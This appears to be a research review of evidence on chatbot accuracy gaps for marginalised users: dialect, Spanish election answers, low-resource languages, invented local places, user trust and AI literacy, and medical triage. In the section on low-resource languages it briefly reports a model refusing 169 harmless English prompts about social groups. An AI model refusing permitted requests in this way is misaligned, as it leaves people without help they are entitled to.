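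The largest gap comes from an experiment in *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), in which real people asked a customer-service agent running on GPT-4o to change or return orders from a shop. A task counted as a success if the agent updated the shop's records correctly and gave the customer all the necessary information. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks for White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the task. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 participants. Success rates for young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria did not differ reliably from those for young adults in the United States.

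An eleven-point gap is large, but it doesn't come only from the model. Success also depended on what the participants typed, and they may have conveyed the details of the task differently. GPT-4o is also now an old model. On the other hand, the researchers used people's own messages, while many studies generate dialect automatically from standard English. According to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), such artificial dialect understates the effects of real dialect.

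### The same question in English and Spanish

Comparisons between languages give more direct evidence, because researchers can ask the same question in two languages and check both answers against the same facts. In June 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, did this with questions about voting in ten US states. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) covers 2,400 answers from the default free models of six companies: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark.

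For each state, the researchers wrote 15 ordinary voter questions and five leading questions that contained false or misleading claims. They asked each model every question once in English and once in Spanish, with web search available. Analysts then checked the answers to the ordinary questions against official sources.

| Answers to ordinary voter questions | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | 71% | 55% |
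| Right at the core, but incomplete or unclear | about 17% | about 27% |
| Outdated or wrong | 12% | 18% |

The share of outdated or wrong answers was 1.5 times as high in Spanish, but most of the extra failures were omissions. The researchers classed an answer as incomplete if what it left out could lead a voter to miss a deadline, lose a ballot or get turned away at the polling place. These omissions may be harder to notice than errors, because everything in the answer is true.

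The gap was especially wide for one of the simplest questions, "Can I vote by mail in [state]?" Six models answered it for ten states in each language. About 46 of the 60 English answers (77%) were accurate and complete, compared with about 25 of the 60 Spanish answers (42%). Muse Spark gave a complete Spanish answer only for Arizona, and DeepSeek only for Colorado and Michigan.

De la Fuente and colleagues suggest that literal translation contributed, for instance by blurring the difference between a polling place and a county election office. Search may also have contributed. Only a third of the answers that cited no sources were complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish, probably because the model hadn't searched. The models did about equally well in both languages at rejecting false claims in the leading questions (91% in English and 89% in Spanish). Journalists and fact-checkers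 have covered many of those claims, whereas practical rules differ between states and keep changing.

The researchers chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be nationwide. They asked each question only once and reached five of the six models through developers' interfaces, which may behave differently from the public apps. The results also predate the autumn election campaign. In October, OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT now included voting information compiled with state and local election officials, across languages. This may well have narrowed the gap in ChatGPT, at least for elections.

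### Languages with less text

Chatbots can be expected to do worse in low-resource languages, which have little digital text for training models, than in Spanish, which has an enormous amount. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of earlier research, reports higher error rates in Swahili and Burmese than in English. It also cites a test of everyday cultural knowledge in which models did well on questions about the United States and much worse on questions about Ethiopia asked in Amharic.

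*Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) compared models with native speakers on a grammar test that used invented words. Models generally beat people in English and Spanish, with several scoring 100% in Spanish, but generally not in Greek or Catalan. A language's number of speakers predicted the models' accuracy better than the difficulty of its grammar did. The relationship is imperfect, though, since in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) GPT-4o understood text as well as people did in Spanish but not in English.

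A model's refusals also vary by language. GPT-5.2 refused 169 harmless prompts about social groups in English and none in Swahili, according to *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). Swahili speakers were better off in this test. But if refusals depend on English wording, as the paper suggests, the model may also fail to refuse Swahili prompts when a refusal would protect the user.

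Few studies have counted the factual errors current chatbots make when answering the same practical questions in English and in a language such as Amharic. The tests above measure grammar, comprehension or refusals, or use older models. Research on detecting health misinformation also mostly covers English. *Evaluating Health Misinformation in Low-Resource Languages* (Farid, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 43 papers, 72% of which studied only English. Bangla has well over 200 million speakers but had no expert-checked set of health claims for such work until Farid, Alam and colleagues translated one. It seems safe to expect a larger gap for languages like Amharic than for Spanish, especially since an emergency text service has misread messages in Arabic and Nepali, but nobody knows how much larger.

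### Questions about neglected places

Marginalised people may also get worse answers because of the places they ask about. In *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, Chen, Weng and Moro (2026) asked five models to recommend restaurants in 304 neighbourhoods of five US cities, in nearly a million queries. On average, they could not match 31% of the recommendations to a real local restaurant. This share was higher in neighbourhoods with fewer graduates, fewer visitors and fewer online reviews.

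The rate of invented restaurants was also higher in richer neighbourhoods once the researchers had allowed for the other differences, so poverty alone doesn't explain the pattern. They suggest that wealthy areas have more small restaurants that locals know but that aren't documented online. Newer models invented fewer places (24% for GPT-6 Luna, against 35% for the older GPT-4o-mini). Web search reduced the rate reliably in only two of the five cities. The models invented almost no restaurants when the researchers gave them a list of real ones to choose from.

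An invented restaurant wastes an evening at worst, but an invented food bank, free clinic or legal-aid office could matter much more. Chen and colleagues did not test whether chatbots also invent these services, which often have little online presence.

### Free and paid versions

People with little money are more likely to use a free chatbot, but no published study seems to compare the accuracy of the free and paid versions of the same chatbot on the same questions. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue tested only default free models. The States United Democracy Center, a US nonprofit, collected nearly 1,000 answers about elections in late 2025 and early 2026, and fewer than half directed voters to their state's official election website. According to CyberScoop, it tested ChatGPT's free tier and the AI in Google Search because both are free and easy to access, so it didn't compare them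 with paid versions either.

Indirect evidence suggests that paying for a chatbot helps somewhat. Subscribers usually get stronger models and more computing time per answer, and newer or larger models did better in several of the tests above. But a stronger model may guess more, as Claude Opus 5.5 does compared with Gemini 4 Argon, so a subscriber might get more right answers but no fewer false ones.

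Which free model people use may matter more than whether they ask in English or Spanish. In the election audit, the share of English answers that were accurate and complete ranged from 61% for Muse Spark to 89% for GPT-5.5, a wider gap than the average between English and Spanish. GPT-5.5 reached 82% in Spanish, which was better than Muse Spark, DeepSeek, Sonnet or Grok did in English. Switching is free, but people have to know that the models differ, and the ranking may change with the next release.

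## Do experience with chatbots and knowledge of AI make people better judges of their answers?

Experience with chatbots, knowledge of how AI works, and knowledge of the subject could each make people less likely to accept a chatbot's wrong answer. Researchers often group the three together, but a person can easily have one without the others. For example, a student may ask ChatGPT for help every day without knowing how it produces text.

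If practice with chatbots makes people better judges of their answers, the gap between new and experienced users should shrink by itself as chatbots spread. If knowledge of AI does, courses on AI might help. If people mostly need to know the subject they are asking about, neither practice nor courses will help someone much with an unfamiliar illness or a first court summons.

### Heavier users trust chatbots more

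*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025. Each respondent rated their trust in six sources of information, including chatbots, on two of six topics. Between 63% and 71% trusted chatbots at least somewhat on every topic except personal relationships, where 38% did. Respondents generally trusted experts, online search, and friends and family more than chatbots, and newspapers and social media less.

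Regular use, meaning at least once a week, was by far the strongest predictor of trust. Enock and Margetts write that regular users were between 3.27 and 4.54 times more likely to trust chatbots, depending on the topic. Their full results show that these figures are odds ratios, which overstate differences in likelihood when the outcome is common. On legal matters, 69% of all respondents trusted chatbots at least somewhat, and about 68% of the sample were regular users. An odds ratio of 4.54 then implies that about 80% of regular users trusted chatbots, against about 46% of everyone else, which makes regular users about 1.7 times as likely to trust them.

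The same calculation for the other topics gives the rough estimates below. It ignores the survey's adjustments for age, gender, education and politics.

| Topic | Odds ratio | Regular users who trust chatbots (estimate) | Everyone else (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal matters | 4.54 | 80% | 46% |
| Climate change | 4.17 | 80% | 49% |
| Health | 3.64 | 76% | 47% |
| Personal relationships | 3.52 | 46% | 20% |
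| Public services | 3.39 | 79% | 53% |
| Elections | 3.27 | 72% | 44% |

Having a degree made no detectable difference to trust in chatbots on any topic. Each extra decade of age was associated with 12% to 14% higher odds of trusting them on elections, law and health.

The survey is weak evidence about people who struggle online. Its respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 93% of them had used an LLM. Enock and Margetts cite a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC in which 58% of the UK public had used one. In their own sample, 59% had a degree and 89% rated their digital skills as good or very good. Their finding that education had no effect may not hold among people who left school early.

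Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, found a similar link among 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, two thirds of whom studied computer science. Students who used ChatGPT more than once a week averaged 3.43 on a five-point trust scale, compared with 2.85 for the rest. After adjustment for students' familiarity with LLMs and self-rated understanding of them, frequent users had about three times the odds of giving a higher trust rating.

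By contrast, students who said they understood how LLMs work trusted ChatGPT less (3.06) than those who said they didn't or weren't sure (3.35). That difference was only just statistically significant (p = .049), and it is based on students' own opinion of their understanding. Computer science students, who presumably do know more, trusted ChatGPT about as much as everyone else.

The link between use and trust does not appear everywhere, since Denecke and Gabarron found none in their survey on health advice.

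### Why use need not improve judgement

Both studies collected data at only one point in time, so neither shows that using a chatbot makes people trust it. People who already trust chatbots probably use them more, and people who get a bad answer early on may stop using them. Enthusiasm for new technology could also increase both trust and use.

Greater trust may also be justified. Chatbots answer most everyday questions correctly, and someone who has asked hundreds of such questions may have learned this. Enock and Margetts asked how far people trust chatbots in general, so their survey cannot distinguish well-founded trust from blind trust.

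Experience improves judgement only if people find out which answers were wrong. Two of the computer science students whom Bouyzourn and Birch interviewed had checked ChatGPT's answers. One stopped trusting it to gather information after he looked up its references and found that they did not exist. The other came to trust it more because the answers he checked were accurate or close enough.

People without professional help get no such feedback on many of the questions that matter most to them. If a chatbot wrongly tells a woman that she doesn't qualify for a benefit, she won't apply, and nothing will reveal the mistake. She may well remember the exchange as helpful.

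*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) cites research attributing shallow self-evaluation to a lack of feedback and a poor understanding of AI's limits. It also describes how instant, fluent answers remove the sense of difficulty that normally prompts people to check. This effect seems strongest in novices.

Experience seems to help some people. In Hossain's study of American undergraduates, students said their use of LLMs became less dependent and more deliberate as they gained experience and knowledge. This is the students' own account, and they were at a university, where lecturers give feedback on essays.

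### A month of practice

Following the same people over time is a better way to find out what practice does. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, a study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 people from the United States and the United Kingdom for four weeks. Participants judged whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or AI-generated fakes.

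Participants took part in three sessions, two weeks apart. In each session, they first judged four items alone, then discussed them with a chatbot running on GPT-4o, which searched the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer. Finally, they judged new items alone.

While the chatbot was available, discussion with it raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. People who started with the wrong answer changed their minds in 81% of conversations.

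Participants' unaided judgement did not improve. They were 15.3 points less accurate on the new items at the end of the last session than at the end of the first, and nearly all of the decline came from fake items they took for real. Accuracy at the start of each session, before the chatbot said anything, fell by 6.8 points, but this could be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7).

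Rani and colleagues acknowledge that the score at the start of a session is the better measure of lasting skill. They suggest that the steeper fall at the end of sessions reflects tiredness or short-term dependence on the chatbot, from which people partly recovered before the next session. The study had no control group, so people might have got worse anyway as the task became tedious. Later items may also have been harder, and each person judged only a few at a time. The results are fairly good evidence that a month of practice did not make people better at spotting fakes, but only weak evidence that it made them worse.

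Many participants thought they had learned something. The researchers classed 18 of the 67 as having begun sceptical and grown confident in the AI. One of them complained in the first session that the AI cited no sources, but said in the last that it had taught them to cross-check information. However, the group's accuracy did not rise.

The study also measured whether people got better at spotting fake news, which is a different skill from spotting a chatbot's hallucinations. Before it began, the researchers removed the six items that their chatbot got wrong, so the chatbot was almost always right and it was reasonable for participants to learn to agree with it.

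### When the chatbot is wrong

Researchers seldom test directly how well people judge chatbots' answers. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that few studies measure people while they work with an AI. It cites the ChatBench experiment, which showed that an AI's accuracy alone does not predict how accurate a person working with it will be.

*The Decision to Verify* is one of the few studies to look separately at right and wrong chatbot answers. Participants answered questions with the help of a chatbot whose first answer was sometimes wrong, and the researchers recorded whether each person ended up with the correct answer. People who trusted the chatbot more did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong. Digital literacy helped when the chatbot was wrong.

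Greater familiarity was also associated with fewer correct answers when the chatbot was wrong. If the study meant familiarity with chatbots, this is some of the most direct evidence that experience does not protect people and may even make them less cautious. But the result is a correlation, and people familiar with chatbots may differ from others in ways the study did not measure.

Trust seems to make people more accepting of everything a chatbot tells them. Together with the UK survey, this suggests that regular users trust chatbots more and therefore miss more of their errors. The explanation is plausible, but no study here has followed the same people from regular use to trust to missed errors.

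### Knowing less about AI and wanting it more

In four polls reported in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025), 64% to 74% of respondents expected people who understand AI to be the keenest on it. The researchers also asked 36 executives at a large European insurance company which customers they would target with new AI products, and all 36 chose those who know more about AI.

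In seven studies by the same researchers, people who knew less about AI were usually more receptive to it, meaning more inclined to use it.

A study of 27 countries found that those with more AI "talent" were less receptive to AI, even after adjustment for life expectancy, schooling and income. It measured AI knowledge with a talent index that draws on AI-related job titles, programming activity and coursework. It measured receptivity with a 2021 Ipsos poll that asked, for example, whether AI products make life easier. This comparison is less relevant than the others, because a country can have thousands of AI engineers and a public that knows little about AI, and because the poll predates ChatGPT.

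The remaining studies tested people with questions that have right and wrong answers, which avoids the main weakness of self-ratings. One test had 25 questions on where AI is used, how it works, how to use it well and what rules apply. The other had 17 questions drafted by ChatGPT and Claude, one for each of Long and Magerko's competencies. Using two tests made it less likely that the results reflected the peculiarities of one.

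In one study, 234 undergraduates took the 25-question test and then saw an example of a chatbot's writing. They rated how much they would use a free chatbot for four writing assignments, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (handing in its text unchanged). Each extra right answer on the test was associated with a rating 0.05 points lower, or about half a point lower for ten more right answers.

Another study asked 401 people how often they had used five kinds of AI tool, such as image generators and writing assistants, in the previous six months. Those with lower scores on the 17-question test reported more use, even after adjusting for general knowledge, readiness to adopt new technology, desire for independence and gender. This does not match surveys of the wider public, such as Savoldi and colleagues' Italian survey, in which graduates were more likely than others to use chatbots. But education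 is not the same as AI knowledge, and the study of 401 people included tools such as website designers and meditation apps.

A third study asked 1,006 Americans, who matched the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and region, whether they would prefer a human or an AI to do five tasks, such as creating a recipe or suggesting what to do on a date. People who answered nine more of the 25 questions correctly on a test of AI knowledge leaned towards the human by about 0.9 points more on a seven-point scale.

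Tully and colleagues explain the link by how magical AI seems. Someone who doesn't know how a machine can write a funny story may be astonished that it can, while someone who knows that it learns from patterns in text will be less impressed. In the third study, people with lower scores agreed more strongly with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". This sense of magic accounted for roughly a tenth to a third of the link, judging by the study's estimates.

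In a further study of 1,000 people, low scorers felt more awe at AI than high scorers, but they also rated it as less capable and feared its effect on humanity more. This makes it hard to dismiss them as gullible, since people can be in awe of AI without believing that it is accurate.

Careless answering may also explain some of these results. Someone who clicks through a survey at random will do badly on the test and, on average, score near the middle of the other scales. In the study of past use, respondents' average use was only about 1.8 on a scale from 1 to 5, so random clickers would look like heavy users who know little about AI. The study's attention checks should have removed the worst cases, but perhaps not every careless respondent.

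### Tasks that need no human qualities

In a study of 1,099 people and 26 tasks, the link between knowing less about AI and wanting it more was weaker for tasks that people saw as objective. The last study, with 1,006 members of a consumer panel, tested this with ten pairs of tasks, each pair from the same field. In news, for example, one task was to write an opinionated editorial and the other was to check facts and sources.

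For tasks like the editorial, which seem to need human qualities such as holding beliefs, people who knew less about AI were again more receptive to using it. For tasks like fact-checking, people who knew more were more receptive. On a seven-point scale, a person with six more right answers out of 17 was about 0.7 points less receptive to AI for the first kind of task and about 0.5 points more receptive for the second.

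Hallucinations do most harm on questions about matters such as a voting deadline, a drug dose or the income limit for a benefit. Answering these is more like fact-checking than writing an editorial, so Tully and colleagues' results suggest that the pattern may reverse, with people who know less about AI more reluctant to use it. Someone who wants advice about a violent partner or a frightening diagnosis may see the chatbot's task as more human, and there the original pattern could apply, with people who know less about AI more willing to use it.

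The seven studies also don't show whether more receptive people are more easily misled, because none of them showed participants a wrong answer from an AI and recorded whether they believed it. Receptive users may check answers more carefully than reluctant ones. Lower AI knowledge might lead people to ask chatbots more of certain kinds of question, and so to see more errors, without making them any worse at noticing those errors.

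### Does knowledge of AI make people more careful?

Some evidence suggests that knowledge of AI does. At the minority-serving university that Hossain studied, each extra point on a seven-point scale of AI literacy was associated with about 90% lower odds that a student was a "dependent" user rather than a "strategic" one. If AI knowledge caused this difference, teaching it would be very worthwhile.

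The figure probably exaggerates the effect. Students rated both their literacy and their habits in the same questionnaire, using similar statements. One literacy statement is "I can detect errors and bias in AI-generated content," and one statement about strategic use is that the student verifies facts against authoritative sources. Students who think of themselves as careful are likely to agree with both. Seven of the 13 literacy statements also cover past experience with LLMs, so the scale mixes knowledge with use. Only 17 students were in the dependent group.

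Hossain did not check whether the statements mean the same thing to students of different ethnic groups or to those who are the first in their family to attend university, so he treats comparisons between such groups as exploratory.

Other evidence suggests that people who consider themselves knowledgeable about AI can be worse at judging their own performance when using it. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 Americans 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. They had to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least once for each problem. They rated their confidence in each answer and, at the end, estimated how many they had got right.

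Participants using ChatGPT solved 13 problems on average, compared with 9.5 in an earlier study of 3,543 people without AI. But on average they thought they had solved 16.5, more than the 16 solved by the best participants.

The participants were also poor at telling which of their answers were wrong. Their average confidence was 82 out of 100 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65, slightly more than people working with it. Overall, participants caught too few of its mistakes to make up for the correct answers they lost.

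At the end, participants rated their AI literacy in three areas: technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical skill. Those who rated their technical understanding higher overestimated their scores by more, while the other two ratings had no reliable link with overestimation. None of the three ratings was associated with a better score. A second study of 452 people found the same general pattern. It paid participants for accurate self-assessment and had its own group without AI.

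The link with technical understanding was weak (a correlation of .21) and may come from the questionnaire, since people who overrate their knowledge of AI are likely to overrate their test scores too. The finding counts against the assumption that people who feel they understand AI will notice its mistakes, but it doesn't show that learning about AI makes anyone overconfident. Knowing how a model is trained doesn't help someone see which of 20 logic answers is wrong, and Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with these systems.

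The studies of AI knowledge disagree less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Tully and colleagues tested people's knowledge of AI and measured their enthusiasm for it. Hossain asked students about their knowledge and habits. Fernandes and colleagues compared people's self-rated knowledge with how accurately they judged their own scores. None tested people's knowledge of AI and then counted how many AI errors they caught. Experiments that teach people about AI come closer to doing this.

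### Knowing the subject

Subject knowledge should be the most direct protection against being misled, since a person who already knows the answer doesn't depend on the chatbot being right. Khurana and colleagues' study of software help suggested the same, but researchers have seldom compared how people with and without subject knowledge judge the same wrong answers.

Much of the available evidence is about people's confidence in their own ability, which is only loosely related to knowledge. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes a survey of 319 people who gave 936 examples of using generative AI in office and professional work. By their own account, those who trusted the AI more put less effort into critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own abilities did more to evaluate and steer its output.

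Confidence can also make people reject good advice. In an experiment with 249 people that Koch describes, those who overestimated their competence tended to ignore AI recommendations that they should have accepted. A man who is sure he understands tenancy law may dismiss a correct warning that he is about to miss a deadline. Unlike real knowledge, which should help people tell right answers from wrong ones, confidence alone only makes them reject more answers of both kinds.

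In a further experiment, 301 participants had to judge an LLM's answers by their wording alone. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. People who don't know the subject can't judge the reasoning in a long explanation and can only see that it is long.

Knowledge of AI is also hard to separate from general knowledge. In Tully and colleagues' study of past AI use, people who scored higher on the AI test also tended to score higher on 20 questions about history, biology, geography and literature (a correlation of .51). A study that finds better judgement among people who know more about AI may therefore be measuring the effect of their general knowledge, unless it tests both.

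Many people in marginalised communities know a great deal about their own work, land, neighbourhood or long-term illness, and may be excellent judges of a chatbot's answers on those subjects. But they are likely to ask it about things they don't know, such as what a government letter means when it is in a language they read poorly, and there they are less able to judge the answer.

### What would settle the question

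A long experiment with randomised access could answer most of this. Researchers would recruit people who don't yet use chatbots, test their knowledge of AI and a few practical subjects, and give a random half of them access for six months or more. Every month, both groups would judge a mixture of right and wrong chatbot answers on matters where a mistake does no harm. Random assignment would rule out the explanation that trusting people choose to use chatbots more. The group without access would show how much of any change comes from boredom or harder questions, which the MIT study could not.

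The relevant measure is the share of right answers people accept minus the share of wrong answers they accept. Suppose new users accept 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and after six months they accept 90% and 65%. The difference has shrunk from 30 points to 25, so their judgement has become slightly worse, but a trust survey would show only that their trust had risen. They may still be better off overall if most of the answers they get are right.

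Testing participants' knowledge at the start would show whether those who know more about AI or the subject begin as better judges or improve faster. The researchers could also tell some participants each month which answers had been wrong, to find out whether experience helps only with feedback.

Such an experiment would be difficult where most people already use chatbots, because the group not given access could use one anyway. It would be easier where few people do, for example where mobile data is expensive and the researchers could pay for it. Existing research has also mostly missed these places.

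Participants in the studies above were unusually well placed to judge a chatbot. In Fernandes and colleagues' first study, about two thirds had at least a bachelor's degree and 89% were native English speakers. Tully and colleagues mostly used undergraduates and online panels, and even their 27-country comparison drew on a poll of people already online. Hossain's university sample is the clearest exception, but everyone in it had reached higher education.

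Some of the samples were ethnically mixed. In the MIT study, 15% of participants were Black and another 15% had a mixed background, but everyone had to be proficient in English and comfortable completing 40-minute tasks on a website. None of these studies set out to include people who read with difficulty, share a phone or use a chatbot in a low-resource language. Experience with chatbots could affect these people differently. They may have fewer chances to discover that an answer was wrong, and so learn less from using a chatbot, or long experience of bad official advice may have made them more suspicious from the start.

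## What happens when people without professional help rely on chatbots?

Most participants in the studies of judgement had little at stake, unlike someone with chest pain, an eviction notice or a violent partner. If that person can't reach a professional, a chatbot's answer may be the last advice they get before they act.

Researchers have counted many errors when people rely on chatbots without professional help, but they have recorded little harm, and the clearest examples of harm come from court decisions. Discussions of this subject often confuse errors, harm and risk. An error is a wrong answer or decision, which researchers can count even if nobody gets hurt. Harm means that someone ended up worse off, for instance sicker or with their case dismissed. Risk is harm that could plausibly happen but that nobody has recorded.

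### A medical trial with 1,298 people

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help ordinary people work out what is wrong with them and what to do about it. With a group of doctors, they wrote ten scenarios ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening brain haemorrhage. In one, a young man gets a severe headache after a night out (University of Oxford, 2026). In another, a new mother is always breathless and exhausted.

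The researchers recruited 1,298 people in the United Kingdom and asked them to imagine facing a medical scenario at home. Participants had to identify conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, such as calling a doctor or going to hospital. The researchers randomly assigned them to use a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source. They also tested the three models on the scenarios on their own, without participants.

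| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. These headline figures suggest that the chatbots did not help, but they do not support the stronger conclusion in Bean and colleagues' summary, that people are better off with an online search or their own judgement.

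The second column may matter more than the fall from 94.9% to under 34.5%. Someone with a sudden, severe headache needs to know whether to go to hospital, and can learn the name of the condition later. When tested alone, the models chose the wrong course of action in about 44% of cases, so a user who described everything perfectly and followed the advice exactly would still often have made the wrong choice.

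Nobody in the trial was ill, so it measured errors rather than harm. A person with a real headache might describe it more fully or phone a relative. The main results are averages across all participants, so they don't show whether people with less schooling or less practice with chatbots did worse. They do suggest that the public in general, not just people with low literacy, struggled to get good medical advice from these models.

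### Where the conversations broke down

The researchers read 30 of the conversations. According to Nature Asia (2026), participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes replied with misleading or incorrect information. Many replies mixed good and poor recommendations, and participants struggled with this mixture.

Bean and colleagues also found that small details in a user's message, such as a recent trip to Saudi Arabia or a headache that had developed "suddenly", could change a model's answer dramatically. Doctors listen for such details because a sudden headache can be a sign of bleeding and recent travel can point to an unusual infection. Users who don't know this may not think to mention them.

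Tests of medical models usually start from a case that an expert has already organised, whereas a patient starts with a vague complaint. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this the "preformulation gap". Doctors close the gap by asking questions. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the patient's own account matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

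This helps to explain why good scores on medical exams are a poor guide to how well a chatbot will serve the public. Bean and colleagues found that neither standard medical question sets nor conversations with simulated patients would have predicted the failures they saw.

### Newer models

All three models in the trial are now out of date. A better model could help by giving better advice when it has the facts and by asking for the facts it lacks. Most research on newer models tests only the advice, because it doesn't include human participants.

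Chatbots' medical advice remains unreliable in emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, and many of the answers were accurate and safe. But all three models sometimes recommended less urgent care than the patient needed, and their major safety errors occurred mostly in acute, high-risk cases. *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage* found that both models often missed serious causes of low back pain. They generally did better when given well-organised clinical information, which a patient at home is unlikely to have.

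In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot that can draw on a person's medical records. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test on written cases in which the chatbot underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies and overestimated the urgency of 64.8% of cases that people could safely have managed at home. For example, according to *Solidarity or Segregation?* (Barnhart, Comerci and colleagues, 2026), it told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, to seek care within 24 to 48 hours when they needed to go to an emergency department immediately.

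Over-triage does less harm than under-triage, but a needless trip to hospital may cost an uninsured person hundreds of dollars or a day's wages.

The test covered an early version of ChatGPT Health and involved no real patients. *CARE-Bench* argues that the best first reply to a vague symptom may be a well-chosen question and a brief safety warning, rather than a long answer that mixes home remedies with emergency advice. A model that reliably replied this way might avoid much of what went wrong in Bean and colleagues' trial. Nobody seems to have rerun that trial with the leading models of late 2026.

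### Who asks chatbots about their health

In the United States, people with more money and education are more likely to use chatbots for health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) is based on a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults for the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. In the report, a "chatbot health user" is anyone who has ever used a chatbot for at least one of eight health reasons, such as understanding lab results. The table gives some figures from a chart published with the report (Pew Research Center, 2026).

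| Group | Use chatbots for health |
|---|---|
| All adults | 34% |
| Lower income | 28% |
| Middle income | 33% |
| Upper income | 48% |
| High school or less | 23% |
| Some college | 34% |
| College graduate | 44% |
| White | 29% |
| Black | 35% |
| Hispanic | 39% |
| Asian (English speakers only) | 56% |

White Americans are the least likely to use chatbots for health. People without insurance use them more than people with it. In another Pew poll, 11% of uninsured people used AI for health information often or extremely often, compared with 7% of insured people. Healthcare Dive reports that the difference remained after Pew adjusted for age, income and other factors. Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information* reports a similar gap in a poll by KFF, a US health research organisation, in which 40% of uninsured people and 31% of insured people had used AI for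 this purpose in the past year.

Users with low incomes were more likely to turn to AI for health because of cost. In the same poll, reported in KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), 19% of those who used AI for health said the cost of seeing a professional was a major reason. Since 32% of adults had used AI for health, that is about 6% of all adults. Among users with incomes under $40,000, 32% gave cost as a major reason, and 25% said they had no regular doctor or couldn't get an appointment.

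Richer Americans use chatbots more, but poorer users are more likely to be using them because they can't get to a doctor. A wrong answer is probably more dangerous to the poorer group, because nobody else will correct it. Most people still have another source, though. About 80% of adults in the KFF poll had sought health information from a professional in the past year.

Users are mostly satisfied. In the Pew survey, 47% called the information extremely or very helpful, 48% called it somewhat helpful and only 5% thought it unhelpful. But people would probably also call the information helpful if it had wrongly reassured them.

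### Low health literacy and high education

*Are older adults using ChatGPT for medical advice?* (Reading Turchioe, Shamnath and colleagues, 2026) looked directly at health literacy. Of the 574 Americans aged 50 or over who were surveyed, with a mean age of 58, 63% had used ChatGPT for medical information at least once.

Among participants with inadequate health literacy, 79% had used it, compared with 60% of those with adequate health literacy. After adjustment for characteristics such as age, race and education, participants with inadequate health literacy had 2.36 times the odds of having used it. Use also rose with education. People with a graduate degree had 2.57 times the odds of people who had finished their education at high school or earlier.

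The two results can both be true because education and health literacy are different. Graduates may use ChatGPT for health because they use it for everything. People who find medical information hard to follow, whatever their schooling, may like a source that explains things in simple words and lets them ask again. The survey didn't cover motives, so both explanations are guesses.

The estimate for health literacy is also imprecise. Only 112 participants had inadequate literacy according to the paper's table, and the true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 4.5. The table implies that 80% of participants had adequate literacy, but the figure in the text is 71%. All participants came from an online panel, and almost a third had a graduate degree, so older people who rarely go online could behave quite differently.

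An earlier survey found that people who used ChatGPT for health were less educated than those who did not. In mid-2023, Ayo-Ajibola, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the Adoption and Experiences of Users of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Health Information*, surveyed 2,406 Americans from a registry of people willing to join medical research. About half of the users had a bachelor's degree, compared with two thirds of the rest. Users were also more likely to rely on emergency departments, urgent care centres and similar places for their care (52% against 36%). Either the typical user has changed since 2023 or the volunteers in the registry were unusual.

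These surveys are evidence of risk because they show who is exposed to a chatbot's errors. None of them shows that people with low health literacy are misled more often.

### Questions that invite misinformation

Nicholas Tiller, of Harbor-UCLA Medical Center in California, and his colleagues measured chatbots' errors in an audit for the journal BMJ Open. In February 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Grok ten questions on each of five subjects: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. HealthDay (2026) reports that two experts judged 49.6% of the answers problematic and 19.6% highly problematic.

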